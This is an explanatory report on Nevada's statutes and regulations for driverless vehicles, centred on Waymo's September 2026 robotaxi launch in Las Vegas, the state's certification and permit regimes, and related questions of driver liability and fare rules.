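# Nevada's rules for driverless vehicles and Waymo's September 2026 launch in Las Vegas

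## Waymo's Las Vegas launch and the terms needed to follow it

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on request with no human driver. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis in more than a dozen American cities and opened its service to the public in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026. This was its first service in Nevada, whose legislature had authorized autonomous vehicles in 2011. Ordinary traffic law depends heavily on the human driver, whom the state tests, licenses, and fines for running a red light. Because a robotaxi has no human driver, Nevada regulates the vehicle and the company behind it, and divides the work between two agencies.

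### What opened on September 14

Public access was limited at launch. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, described the cars as available to the general public from that day. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, reported more precisely that Waymo would invite members of the public to ride and would start with a few dozen vehicles. More than 100,000 people had already expressed interest, according to Carscoops' *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers That Don't Need* (2026). If "a few dozen" means fifty, there were more than 2,000 interested people per car, so most had to wait.

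It was uncertain how long the general public would have to wait to ride. 蕃新聞's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign coverage, put the expected wait at one to two months. The length of Waymo's invitation stage has varied in other cities. In Houston and Dallas, Waymo reported, it lasted from February to August 2026. In San Diego and Tampa, it ran from early September to October 14, when the service opened to everyone. Las Vegas was not among the cities that opened that day, and a week later Waymo still said it would "gradually welcome more riders over time before opening to everyone" there.

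The service area covers about 24 square miles, though some launch-day coverage, including Zoltek (2026), in *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*, gave the figure as "24 miles". The area runs north from Boulder Junction up the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and east from Spring Valley to Winchester. Destinations include Allegiant Stadium and the Venetian resort, both of which have partnerships with Waymo. Most of the Strip is outside the city limits, in unincorporated Clark County, so "Las Vegas" here means the urban area.

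Most of the cars are Ojais, electric vans that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds and Waymo equips with its sixth-generation driving system. The rest are Jaguar I-Paces, Waymo's older model. Herger called Las Vegas the first Waymo fleet to consist mainly of Ojais, but Carscoops reported the same mix in Denver and San Diego, so it is safer to call it one of the first. Waymo sells its driving system as the "Waymo Driver", a trade name that doesn't determine who or what is legally the driver.

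Waymo had held Nevada's permission to charge fares since August. Neither Reuters nor Carscoops reported a Las Vegas price, and some of the early rides may have been free. When the first passengers rode in Ojais in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo offered select riders free trips while it collected their feedback (Waymo, 2026). According to a Waymo help page for those cities, Ojai rides may be free for some riders early on but will become paid. It is unclear whether Waymo did the same in Las Vegas. This has some legal relevance because Nevada requires a company to have a permit to connect passengers to driverless cars for pay.

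The steps that led to the launch, and the one that followed it, were these:

- Before November 2025: Waymo tried its system in the city on repeated visits, which is why Waymo (2025) wrote of "returning" to Las Vegas.
- November 3, 2025: Waymo announced a service for the following summer and began driving in the city the same day, as Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reported.
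- July 8, 2026: Waymo (2026) announced that rides with nobody behind the wheel would begin "soon", for employees first; Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that they began that day.
- August 2026: Nevada approved applications by Waymo, Tesla and Uber to charge for robotaxi rides, according to Moon (2026), in *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*.
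- September 14, 2026: Waymo began inviting the public to ride.
- October 21, 2026: Waymo added pickups and dropoffs at Harry Reid International Airport for its existing Las Vegas riders.

### What "first service in Nevada" means

On September 14, people who did not work for Waymo could ride in its cars in Las Vegas for the first time. Reuters correctly described the city as Waymo's "first public robotaxi market in Nevada". It also called the launch Waymo's "first foray into Nevada", which is wrong because the company's cars had already driven on Las Vegas streets, with and without a person behind the wheel.

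Zoox, which Amazon owns, carried the public in Las Vegas without a driver before Waymo did. It was already offering rides in November 2025, when Akers described its vehicles in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* as four-seat pods with no steering wheel or pedals. Akers called the rides commercial, but Zoox did not yet charge fares. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) reported that Zoox planned to start charging in the second week of August 2026. When Waymo launched a month later, Reuters counted Zoox as the only robotaxi operator in the city with paid public rides. Zoox also reached the airport first. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported that service on September 3, eleven days before Waymo's launch and almost seven weeks before Waymo's own airport rides.

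Motional, which is majority-owned by the carmaker Hyundai, is harder to classify. It had worked with Uber in Las Vegas since a pilot program in 2022, and in March 2026 it opened its cars to anyone with the Uber app. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, its chief executive, Major (2026), put its total at more than 130,000 public rides. Motional called the cars robotaxis, but Major described this as a "supervised service phase", meaning that a human operator oversaw the driving. A car with such an operator is not a robotaxi in the sense used here. In *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (2026), Major had scheduled the driverless stage for later in the year. On December 2, Uber began matching customers with Motional cars that drove without a human operator, according to Focal News' *Uber, Motional Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in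 Las Vegas* (2026).

When Waymo launched, visitors to the Strip could already pay for a ride in a driverless Zoox pod, or request an Uber and might be matched with a supervised Motional car, so Waymo became the second driverless option.

### Levels of automation

Nevada's statutes use terms from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, to distinguish supervised cars from driverless ones. SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5, based on how a person and the machine share the work of driving. That work includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Three of the levels matter here.

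At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human supervises. On Interstate 15, for example, a commuter's car might stay centered in its lane and keep its distance from the truck in front. The commuter is still driving, even if they feel like a passenger, and must brake if the car doesn't detect a stalled vehicle ahead.

At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the human has to be ready to take over. If the same commuter is in a traffic jam and the car has a level 3 feature made for jams, the commuter can look away from the road to read a message. When the jam clears, the car sounds an alert, and the commuter has to take the wheel again within a short time.

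At level 4, which includes Waymo's service, the car does all of the driving in certain conditions and also copes by itself when something goes wrong. A hotel guest can get into the back seat at the Venetian and sleep all the way to the stadium, because nobody in the car has any part in the driving, even if a sensor breaks on the way. A level 5 car could do the same wherever and whenever a competent human could drive.

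An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. Engineers use the term for level 3 and above. The most important distinction in Nevada's rules is between levels 3 and 4. State law defines a fully autonomous vehicle as one whose system is designed for level 4 or 5. This excludes a level 3 car that drives itself in a traffic jam, because it still needs a licensed person within reach of the wheel.

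Under SAE's standard, a system's level depends on what the manufacturer intends the finished system to do, so a level 4 system remains level 4 while a test operator supervises it from behind the wheel. If Motional designed its system for driverless service, removing the operator in December changed who was responsible for catching mistakes but not the system's level. The level also doesn't measure how well a system drives. A level 4 system can drive badly, and a careful commuter with a level 2 car may well be safer.

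### Operational design domain

These "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A company might limit its system to driving below a certain speed on mapped streets, by day and night, in light rain but not in snow. The manufacturer writes this description because only it knows what it built the system to handle. A level 4 car always has such limits, and without them it would be level 5.

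This domain is different from the service area on a company's map, which shows where the company offers rides. The company can make that area smaller than the technology requires. For example, a tourist on the Strip can't take a Waymo to Hoover Dam because the dam is far outside the company's 24-square-mile service area, but that isn't evidence about whether the car could drive the route. The map also doesn't show which types of road the service uses. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on August 4, 2026, it was still preparing to test driverless cars on the city's freeways. A Dallas rider could therefore travel between two points inside the service area and still not get the quickest route, if that route used a freeway.

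Conditions can also change during a trip. Suppose a dust storm blows in on three cars whose automated systems can't handle thick dust. The driver of the level 2 car, who was already in charge, slows down. The level 3 car alerts its driver, who takes over. The only person in the level 4 car may be a sleeping hotel guest, so the car has to deal with the storm by itself.

### Minimal risk condition

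The third car has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop, that a driverless car must be able to reach if its system fails. SAE applies the term to any trip that cannot or should not continue, so it covers the storm as well as a breakdown.

In a simple case, a sensor on a robotaxi fails on Las Vegas Boulevard, and the driving system responds without any action by the passenger. It detects the fault and works out what the car can still do safely with the remaining sensors. It then slows down, switches on the hazard lights, moves toward the curb and stops where other drivers can see the car.

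Harder cases depend on the word "reasonably". Stopping in the middle lane may be the best option if the steering fails, but it would be a poor one if the steering works and there is an empty hotel driveway thirty yards ahead. A stop can also be safe for the passenger but bad for everyone else, such as when the car blocks the exit of a fire station. A rule that required only a full stop would treat all these cases alike.

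### The two agencies

Under chapter 482A of Nevada's statutes, only the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (the Nevada DMV) may regulate driving technology in the state. It relies on self-certification, a company's own declaration that its vehicles meet the legal requirements. Hoodline (2025) reported that manufacturers must file this declaration before their cars can run on public roads. The Nevada Transportation Authority (the Authority) regulates the business of carrying passengers. Under chapter 706B, it issues the network company permit, which a company needs to connect passengers to driverless cars for pay.

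Waymo supplies the driving system and runs the app, so both sets of questions concern one company. Uber and Motional split these roles. The Nevada DMV handles questions about Motional's car, such as whether it can reach a minimal risk condition. The Authority decides whether Uber may match a paying customer with that car. In August the state approved Uber's application to charge for rides, along with Waymo's and Tesla's.

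## How Nevada law lets a car run with no human driver

The Nevada DMV does its half of this work under chapter 482A, which the legislature wrote in 2011 and revised in 2013 and 2017. The 2017 act lets a car drive itself on a public road with nobody inside, and Waymo depends on that rule. Over the same years, Nevada stopped examining self-driving cars on the road and began to rely on their makers' declarations.

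### Google and the 2011 act

Google started lobbying Nevada shortly after its self-driving car project (later Waymo) became public in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot*. In April 2011 Google's lobbyist, David Goldwater, who also represented two cab companies, presented Assembly Bill 511 (AB 511) to the Assembly's transportation committee. He described the service Waymo now offers in Las Vegas. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) show that he asked members to imagine calling a car by phone and having it arrive "without anybody in it", take them to work and leave to do the same for someone else.

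Goldwater argued largely on economic grounds that a state that got its law "ahead of technology" might attract engineering and manufacturing, and he said Google wasn't asking for money or new tax breaks. When Assemblyman Randy Kirner asked whether anyone had committed to developing the technology in Nevada, Goldwater replied that it was hard to commit to being anywhere in a global economy.

Google may not have needed a law at all. Calo (2011), writing while the bill was in committee, thought that a car could lawfully drive itself where no law forbade it, and that the bill would remove any doubt. Google was already testing in Nevada before the DMV's rules took effect on March 1, 2012. Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self driving vehicles* (2012) reported that the company gave Governor Brian Sandoval a ride in the state capital in July 2011.

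The Assembly passed the bill by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1, according to the Nevada Legislature (2011). Nevada became the first state to authorize autonomous vehicles, but the act contained few rules. Of the seven sections in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2011), five dealt with definitions. The other two required the DMV to write regulations authorizing the cars and to create a driver's license endorsement for them, according to Stinnesbeck's research brief for the legislature. The DMV had suggested the endorsement. The original bill would have created a new class of license, which would have cost the department more to set up.

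The DMV wrote its regulations with help from Google, carmakers, insurers, universities and the police. In the 2012 text on file with the Nevada Legislature, one rule that still matters made the operator of a self-driving car its driver under the traffic laws, even if that person was not in the car.

### The road test of May 2012

On May 1, 2012, before Google got its first testing license, Nevada officials graded a Toyota Prius fitted with Google's self-driving system while riding in it in Las Vegas. Chris Urmson of Google sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong, next to the engineer Anthony Levandowski. Bruce Breslow, who ran the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who oversaw testing and licensing, sat in the back. For each traffic situation, they marked whether the car had managed alone, needed some help or handed full control to the driver.

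Harris obtained the test log and describes it in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. On a drive of 22 kilometers (about 14 miles), the Prius did well in ordinary traffic, stopping for pedestrians, merging onto a freeway and backing off from a weaving cyclist before passing safely. Breslow thought it "perhaps overly cautious" as it approached some traffic lights. The car had more trouble with roadworks. Where a road was partly blocked, it alternated between self-driving and manual control before stopping, and Urmson had to take the wheel. Google's engineers took over twice during the drive, and Wojcik noted that the car needed help with some turns.

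The test wasn't fully independent of Google. The company had mapped the area and chosen the route, and the DMV had agreed to it. Google had also told the DMV that its cars didn't operate in snow, ice or dense fog. The route had no roundabouts, and Breslow told colleagues that the DMV couldn't fail an applicant over a traffic circle if the applicant said the car couldn't handle one yet. This is reasonable if the license covers only the car's operational design domain, but it also lets the company decide much of what it is tested on.

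After a second test in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the license, and on May 4 the Prius received red plates with the number AU-001. According to *Google Gets First Driverless Car License* (Garthwaite, 2012), two licensed drivers had to be in the car at all times, one of them behind the wheel. Google also had to show at least 10,000 miles of autonomous driving and post a $100,000 bond, which covered up to five cars. Google did little testing in Nevada. It worked mostly in California, and when its Nevada license expired in May 2013, it did not renew it for at least eight months.

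State officials no longer ride in the car to test it. The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a slide presentation from February, states that the department "does not test or certify vehicles prior to testing". A short drive would be weak evidence of safety, because a system that ran one red light every 10,000 miles would have a more than 99% chance of completing a 14-mile test without running one. But the 2012 drive let officials see firsthand that the car had trouble with roadworks, and the current procedure includes no equivalent check.

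### The acts of 2013 and 2017

In 2013 the Nevada Legislature put more of the rules into the statute itself, adding sections to *Chapter 482A* (2013) on testing insurance, control of the car, equipment and manufacturers' liability. During a test, a human operator had to monitor the car from a seat where they could take immediate control. The revision also defined "autonomous technology" as technology that could drive a car without a human's active control or monitoring, which excluded aids such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Another new section protected a carmaker from claims over defects that someone else had introduced by converting its car. This benefited companies like Toyota, whose Prius Google had converted.

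The 2017 act, AB 69, carries the name of the Assembly's transportation committee, so the bill doesn't show which companies or agencies pressed for it. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) shows the act's effect more clearly, because it prints the deleted words beside the new ones. The old law required the DMV to set minimum safety standards, restrict testing to particular areas and add any other requirements it considered necessary. AB 69 deleted all three instructions. It also removed the license endorsement from the statute, along with the human operator's duty to monitor the car.

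AB 69 also replaced the 2013 definition with SAE's automation levels and created a category of fully autonomous vehicles, which no longer needed a human on board. The same act set up Nevada's current permit system for robotaxi companies.

### Autonomous and fully autonomous vehicles

The Nevada Legislature's current *Chapter 482A* defines an autonomous vehicle as one with a driving system of level 3, 4 or 5, and a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one with level 4 or 5. Section 482A.070 generally requires an autonomous vehicle to have a human operator who sits within reach of the controls and can take over immediately, but it exempts a fully autonomous vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition. A level 3 car doesn't qualify for this exemption, so it is illegal for a commuter to turn on a level 3 traffic-jam feature and climb into the back seat, even if the car drives perfectly.

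The levels come from the September 2016 edition of SAE's standard, unless the DMV approves a later edition by regulation. It hasn't done so in its current regulations, so a new SAE boundary between levels 3 and 4 would not automatically change Nevada law.

Much of traffic law still assumes that a person is driving. Section 482A.200 bars any interpretation of Nevada traffic law that would require a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle that is driving itself. It also treats the driving system as performing any physical act that traffic law would otherwise require of a human. For example, if a driver must signal before a turn, the system meets that duty by switching on the indicator.

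The second step has an exception for acts that "by their nature can have no application to such a system". The exception clearly covers a rule that a driver must wear glasses, but it is harder to apply to a duty to help an injured person after a crash. The car can stop, and it may be able to call for help, but it can't bandage a wound. The section doesn't settle whether the call would be enough or whether the rest of the duty would no longer apply.

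Section 482A.200 covers physical acts only. It doesn't turn the software into someone who can receive a ticket or pay a fine.

### What the car must be capable of

Nevada's minimal risk rule is narrower than SAE's, which also covers storms. Under chapter 482A, the rule applies only when the driving system fails and can no longer drive within its intended operational design domain. A broken sensor could meet that test, but a dust storm probably wouldn't, because the system would still work and only the weather would be outside the conditions Waymo built it for. On this reading, Nevada doesn't require a robotaxi to be able to stop safely in a storm, although any sensible company would make sure it could.

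The rule also concerns what a car is capable of, which a single event may not prove. If a Waymo with a failed sensor stopped across the exit of a fire station, that would be evidence that the car lacked the required capability, but Waymo could answer that the car was capable of a better stop and had made a mistake.

Read literally, Nevada law requires an autonomous vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic laws only when a human operator is on board. Section 482A.080 forbids testing or operating an autonomous vehicle "with a human operator" unless the vehicle is capable of complying with traffic laws. Section 482A.070, which allows empty cars, refers only to the paragraph on minimal risk, which requires that the car be capable of failing safely.

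The legislature is unlikely to have intended this. Section 482A.200 explains how an empty car's systems perform a driver's duties, which would make little sense if traffic law did not apply to empty cars. AB 69 also provided that its rules for robotaxi companies do not exempt anyone from the laws on operating a motor vehicle. The gap therefore affects what a manufacturer has to certify in advance, but an empty car must still obey traffic law.

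The Nevada DMV can't register an autonomous vehicle unless it has the federally required certification label, on which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. Before 2017, Nevada required the vehicle to meet those standards, but the statute now requires only the label. The DMV still tells companies in its slides that their vehicles must comply with the standards. The label is evidence about the vehicle's design and equipment, but not about whether the system can make a safe left turn. Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford, told Garthwaite in 2012 that states had regulated drivers and the federal government had regulated vehicle design, so it was unclear which should take the lead when a design "mimics a driver."

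### The two routes through the DMV

The DMV's regulations, which share the chapter number *482A* with the statute, give a company one way to get its cars onto the road for testing and another for operation.

To test a vehicle, the manufacturer or developer certifies that the vehicle or its driving system meets sections 482A.070 and 482A.080. The company provides $5 million in insurance or other security and pays $100, plus $20.50 per vehicle for new plates. The DMV reviews the application and issues a testing certificate and red plates. The certificate must stay in the car, and police must be able to examine it even when the car is empty. The company must report certain crashes to the DMV and, according to the agency's slides, traffic violations. Cars used only for testing don't need ordinary registration.

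For operation outside testing, the manufacturer or developer again certifies that the vehicle meets the law. The DMV reviews the paperwork and issues a certificate of compliance, and the owner then registers each car as usual, with proof of insurance. The DMV charges no fee for this certification and requires neither a bond nor crash reports. A company therefore has fewer continuing duties to the DMV when it carries the public than when it tests.

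Certification for operation depends on the make, model and year of the vehicle. The Nevada DMV requires another packet when a company puts its system into a different model, so Waymo would need to certify the Ojai and the Jaguar I-Pace separately. The DMV does not list new software as a reason for a new packet, so Waymo could apparently change how its software handles intersections without certifying the cars again.

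A company may instead get its certificate from a private facility that the DMV has licensed. The facility must post a $500,000 bond and certify that it has the expertise to judge autonomous vehicles. These facilities are the closest thing in the chapter to an outside examiner, but manufacturers may certify their own vehicles.

Tesla's self-certification means only that Tesla declared its system compliant with state standards and that the DMV accepted the paperwork. Press reports sometimes make self-certification sound like an official finding. EVMagz, for example, wrote that Tesla's certification "confirms that Tesla's system meets state safety and operational standards".

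### When Waymo and Tesla filed

The dates of Waymo's filings are not public. The DMV keeps documents about testing and operation confidential unless the company consents or a court orders their release. If Waymo's cars were driving themselves when it returned to Las Vegas in November 2025, it needed a testing certificate by then. Secret Las Vegas' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Vegas 2026*, published before the launch, listed self-certification for operation among the steps Waymo still had to complete. The driverless employee rides in July 2026 could have taken place under either certificate, because the law also allows tests with nobody in the car. Waymo needed the operation certificate by September 14, when it began carrying the public.

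Tesla's filings are a better guide to how the process works, because a DMV spokeswoman, Hailey Foster, gave some of the dates to a newspaper:

- September 3, 2025: Tesla applied for a testing certificate, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Tesla gets green light to test autopilot in Nevada*.
- September 12, 2025: The DMV processed the application and sent the certificate and plates the same day.
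- Late November 2025: Tesla completed its self-certification for operation, as EVXL's *Tesla Asks Nevada for 5,000 Robotaxis* (2026) reported.
- June 5, 2026: The Authority published notice of Tesla's application to carry paying passengers.

EVXL reported that the first approval took seven days, not nine, but Foster's dates came from the department itself. Either way, Tesla went from its first application to being cleared to operate in about three months. It didn't need a long record of driverless service. Today's regulations have no equivalent of the 10,000 miles that Nevada required of Google in 2012. At the end of May 2026, six months after the certification, independent trackers counted roughly 20 Teslas carrying passengers without a safety driver, all in Texas.

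### The limits on the DMV

The DMV's exclusive power over driving technology also prevents cities and counties from regulating it, but section 482A.100 tightly limits that power. The DMV may adopt regulations on testing and operation only if they "do not impose additional requirements". It can require certification, and it can make rules on plates, registration and driver training, so long as these don't unreasonably impede the cars. A new regulation can't take effect until 180 days after the DMV adopts it.

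If the DMV concluded after a series of incidents that robotaxis should prove they can recognize a fire truck, it couldn't add that test to the certification form, because the statute doesn't require one. It could ask companies for information or ask the legislature to change the law, but the legislature normally meets only every other year.

The penalties are small too. The DMV may fine a company up to $2,500 for a violation of the chapter or its regulations. Fifty cars with the same defect might mean fifty violations, or $125,000, but the section doesn't specify how to count them. Lying is riskier because knowingly falsifying a document for the DMV is a gross misdemeanor, though that offense doesn't cover honest mistakes in a certificate.

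The regulations set out in detail how the DMV can suspend the license of a private certification facility, but they contain no similar procedure for a manufacturer's certificate of compliance. The DMV may have some leverage through its general power over vehicle registration, but chapter 482A doesn't give it a clear way to order a fleet off the road.

The Authority has stronger penalties, now in section 706B.280 of Nevada's statutes, but AB 69 doesn't let it use them for violations involving driving technology. It can suspend a robotaxi company's permit or fine it up to $100,000 per violation. The violation must be willful and endanger the public in a way "unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A". Knowingly sending out cars that can't reach a minimal risk condition is a danger related to chapter 482A, so the Authority can't impose the larger fine for what may be the most serious thing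 a robotaxi company could do wrong. The DMV's $2,500 limit applies instead.

### A red light on the Strip

If a police officer sees a driverless Waymo with one passenger run a red light on Las Vegas Boulevard, the officer has to work out who the driver is, because the traffic rules in chapter 484B apply to drivers. The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 484A.080* (2025) defines "driver".

Normally the driver is the person who drives or has physical control of the vehicle. When an automated driving system is on, the driver is the person who "causes" it to engage. In a fully autonomous vehicle, however, a natural person (a human being) who engages the system isn't the driver unless they also own the vehicle.

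This exception protects the passenger, who doesn't own the car, even if they started the ride by tapping a screen and so arguably caused the system to engage. It also protects a Waymo technician who switched the system on at the depot that morning.

Waymo is the best candidate for driver. It causes the system to engage by sending the car to the passenger, and the exception doesn't apply to it because a company isn't a natural person. Waymo still counts as a "person" under the main rule, because Nevada's statutes generally use that word to include companies, and the legislature's choice of "natural person" for the exception suggests that it meant something wider by "person" alone. The officer could therefore treat Waymo as the driver under section 484A.080 and cite it for the red light under chapter 484B.

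Waymo could respond that the passenger's tap engaged the system and that the company only supplied the car. The passenger is exempt, so on that view the car had no driver when it ran the light. A court would probably resist a reading that left nobody responsible. In their summary of AB 69, the legislature's lawyers interpreted "driver" to include the owner of a fully autonomous vehicle, which would also make Waymo the driver if it owns the car.

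Who counts as the driver depends on the car. If a level 3 car runs a red light in traffic-jam mode, the commuter who turned the feature on is the driver and gets the ticket. A woman may legally sleep in the back of her own level 4 car, but she can still be liable if it runs a red light. She is the driver because she owns the car and switched on the system.

A ticket is also easier to justify than a DMV fine. Running one red light doesn't show that a car is incapable of obeying traffic law, and section 482A.080 may not require an empty car to have that capability. Running twenty red lights in a month would be much better evidence, but the DMV might not find out because, according to its slides, only companies that are testing have to report traffic violations.

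An officer who stops a driverless car still needs someone to ticket. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo and called a remote company representative. The officers declined to write a citation, according to The Star's *If a driverless Waymo commits a traffic violation, who gets the ticket?* (2025). Nevada's AB 69 solves at least part of this problem by requiring each robotaxi company to keep a registered agent in the state, who can accept legal papers on its behalf.

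A Motional car on an Uber trip would be a harder case, because two companies are involved. If Uber's request sets the car in motion, Uber may have caused the system to engage. If Motional's staff or software must accept the request first, Motional is more likely to be the driver. An officer at the roadside can't see which happened, and the answer may be in a contract between the two companies. Nevada officials have recognized that the law is unclear. In January 2026, a working group of the state's traffic safety committee met for the first time, aiming to clarify the responsibilities of agencies, manufacturers and developers.

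## When a robotaxi company needs a permit to carry passengers, and what the permit demands

A company whose cars have cleared the DMV may drive them empty around Las Vegas, but it needs a permit from the Authority to sell rides in them. The permit requirement applies to autonomous vehicle network companies. *Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Revised Statutes defines such a company as "an entity that, for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous ..." able to provide transportation services.

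A company doesn't have to own cars to meet this definition, so Uber meets it when it matches a paying customer with a driverless Motional car. An app that offered only level 3 cars would not, because those cars aren't fully autonomous. Transportation services are rides between points that the passengers choose, and they last from when the company accepts a request until the last passenger gets out. The chapter probably wouldn't cover a driverless shuttle that ran only between one hotel and the stadium, because the operator would have chosen both points.

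### Taxis, ride-hailing and testing

Taxi companies work under chapter 706, and in Clark County they are regulated by a separate agency, the Taxicab Authority. A taxi can wait at a stand for whoever walks up, but a robotaxi serves only people who have already requested a ride. While it is available for work, a robotaxi can't park within 50 feet of a taxi stand unless it is serving one of those passengers or has special permission. A taxi company can also use driverless cars, but it needs more approvals than Waymo. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Use of fully autonomous vehicles*, it must hold a network company permit and a second permit to use the cars, and then get the Taxicab Authority's authorization.

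Nevada calls ride-hailing companies with human drivers "transportation network companies" and regulates them under Chapter 706A of the Nevada Administrative Code. A driverless network company permit exempts its holder from the taxi and ride-hailing chapters, but only for services the permit covers. Uber therefore can't use its driverless permit to cover its human drivers.

The supervised Motional cars that Uber offered from March 2026 are harder to classify. If Motional designed them for level 4, they were fully autonomous even with an operator behind the wheel. In that case, a literal reading of the definition made Uber a network company for those rides, five months before the Authority approved its application. Uber could argue that a ride with a human operator falls under the ordinary ride-hailing rules, although chapter 706B makes no exception for a car with an operator in it. Uber or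 Motional may also have had some other authorization for the service.

A company that is only testing needs the DMV's certificate but not the Authority's permit. It can carry people during tests as long as nobody pays to be connected with a vehicle.

### What counts as compensation

Waymo began carrying its own employees in Las Vegas on July 8, 2026, six weeks before the Authority approved its application. If they rode free, Waymo didn't need a permit. Some may have been riding as part of their jobs, but the definition concerns money a company receives for connecting a passenger to a car, not wages it pays. Zoox's pods were also carrying employees near its offices by the summer of 2023, under the DMV's testing approval, according to Vegas Inc's *Robotaxis green-lighted to hit Las Vegas roads*. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025) announced Zoox's request for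 a permit about a year and a half later.

The answer would change if Waymo charged its employees, even at a discount, because the definition has no exception for a company's own staff.

By the same reasoning, Zoox didn't need a permit to give free rides to the public, but the Authority issued one anyway. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated June 18, allowed Zoox to carry passengers in Clark County "as free rides only", in up to 65 vehicles, while its full application was pending. The permit's number, AVNC 001, suggests Zoox was the first company to get one under the 2017 act.

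It is unclear from the permit why free rides needed one. The Authority may interpret "compensation" to include benefits other than fares, such as publicity or payments from the venues that Zoox serves. Parts of the statute fit that reading. For example, a receipt must itemize the fare "if any", so the legislature expected network companies to give some free rides. But "if any" could equally refer to an occasional free ride from a company that normally charges. Zoox may also have preferred to get permission rather than argue about whether it needed it, since it was applying for the right to charge anyway.

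The narrow reading of "compensation" as payment is more natural. If publicity or useful data counted, almost every ride would be "for compensation," and Waymo's employee rides would have needed a permit too. But the statute doesn't define the word, and the Authority's treatment of Zoox suggests that it applies the word more broadly in practice.

The question matters because free services can be large. Akers reported that Zoox opened to the public on September 10, 2025, with rides between five places, including Resorts World, the Luxor and New York-New York. By August 2026, Zoox said it had carried nearly a million people in Las Vegas for free, according to Fortune (2026). The article also cited reports of up to 350,000 rides, which would be consistent with Zoox's figure if each ride carried nearly three people on average. On the narrow reading, a company could run a service of that size with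 no duty under chapter 706B to inspect its cars, protect its passengers' data or answer their complaints.

Zoox needed federal approval as well as the Authority's before it could charge for rides, because a pod with no steering wheel doesn't meet several national safety standards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that paid rides would come "upon receiving regulatory approval". NHTSA (2025), the federal road safety agency, exempted the pods in August 2025 for a demonstration program. It didn't allow commercial use until the summer of 2026, days before Zoox announced its fares, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge, according to Funk and O'Neil's *Some robotaxis approved to run without steering wheels*. Paid rides began on August 10, 2026, and later that month InsideEVs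 reported that Zoox held a permit for 100 vehicles.

Suppose Resorts World pays Waymo $15 to take a guest to Allegiant Stadium, and the guest pays nothing. Waymo needs a permit for this ride, because the definition requires compensation but doesn't specify who has to pay it. The answer is less clear if the hotel pays a flat fee to sponsor a branded pickup spot and Waymo lets everyone ride from it for free, because Waymo could call the fee advertising revenue. The Authority would have a stronger case that the money is compensation if the fee rose with the number of rides.

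The hotel might need a permit itself if its concierge books the car and adds the cost to the guest's room bill, because it would arguably be connecting a passenger to a driverless car for compensation. The Authority's regulations have a more sensible category, "broker", for anyone other than a network company who sells or arranges these rides. Brokers must follow the Authority's rules, including a ban on soliciting passengers, but the regulations don't create a separate permit for them.

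### From booking to receipt

These regulations, Chapter 706B of the Nevada Administrative Code, took effect on August 30, 2018. Together with the statutory chapter of the same number, they cover a ride from the first display of the price to the receipt.

A company that charges fares must disclose its rates, and how it calculates a fare, on its website or in its app. When Zoox announced its fares, it said they would depend on a base rate, distance and time but declined to give more detail, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis in Vegas* (2026). This was lawful as long as riders could find the rates in the app once Zoox started charging. A company that charges fares must also offer each passenger an estimate before they get in, and it can accept only electronic payment.

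The regulations also require the company to file its base rate with the Authority and to charge exactly the rates in its application. Higher prices at busy times could comply if the application included the formula for them. During a declared emergency, the company can't charge more than the base rate it had on file when the emergency began. Read strictly, the ban on charging less would apply to free introductory rides, so a company planning to offer them should include them in the rates in its application.

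Before the passenger gets in, the company has to give them the car's license plate number. This helps passengers find the right car on the Strip, where several identical white vans may be waiting outside the same hotel.

Each company must adopt a policy against discrimination on grounds that include race, religion, sex, disability and age. The statute makes no exception for children, so a rule that nobody under 18 may ride alone would be hard to reconcile with the word "age". A company can't charge a passenger extra because of a physical disability. It must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible car, but it doesn't have to own one. If it has no suitable car, it must direct the passenger to another provider that does, "if available". If no such provider is available, the company has still met its duty under this section. The regulations also require companies to follow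 applicable federal rules on disability and transportation, as those rules stood on January 2, 2002.

During the ride, the company can't take the passenger to the wrong place or use a longer route than necessary, which the statute defines as any route other than the cheapest for the passenger. The statute excuses actions consistent with the car's operational design domain or technological capabilities. A robotaxi could therefore avoid Interstate 15 if its system couldn't yet handle freeways, even though the passenger might pay more.

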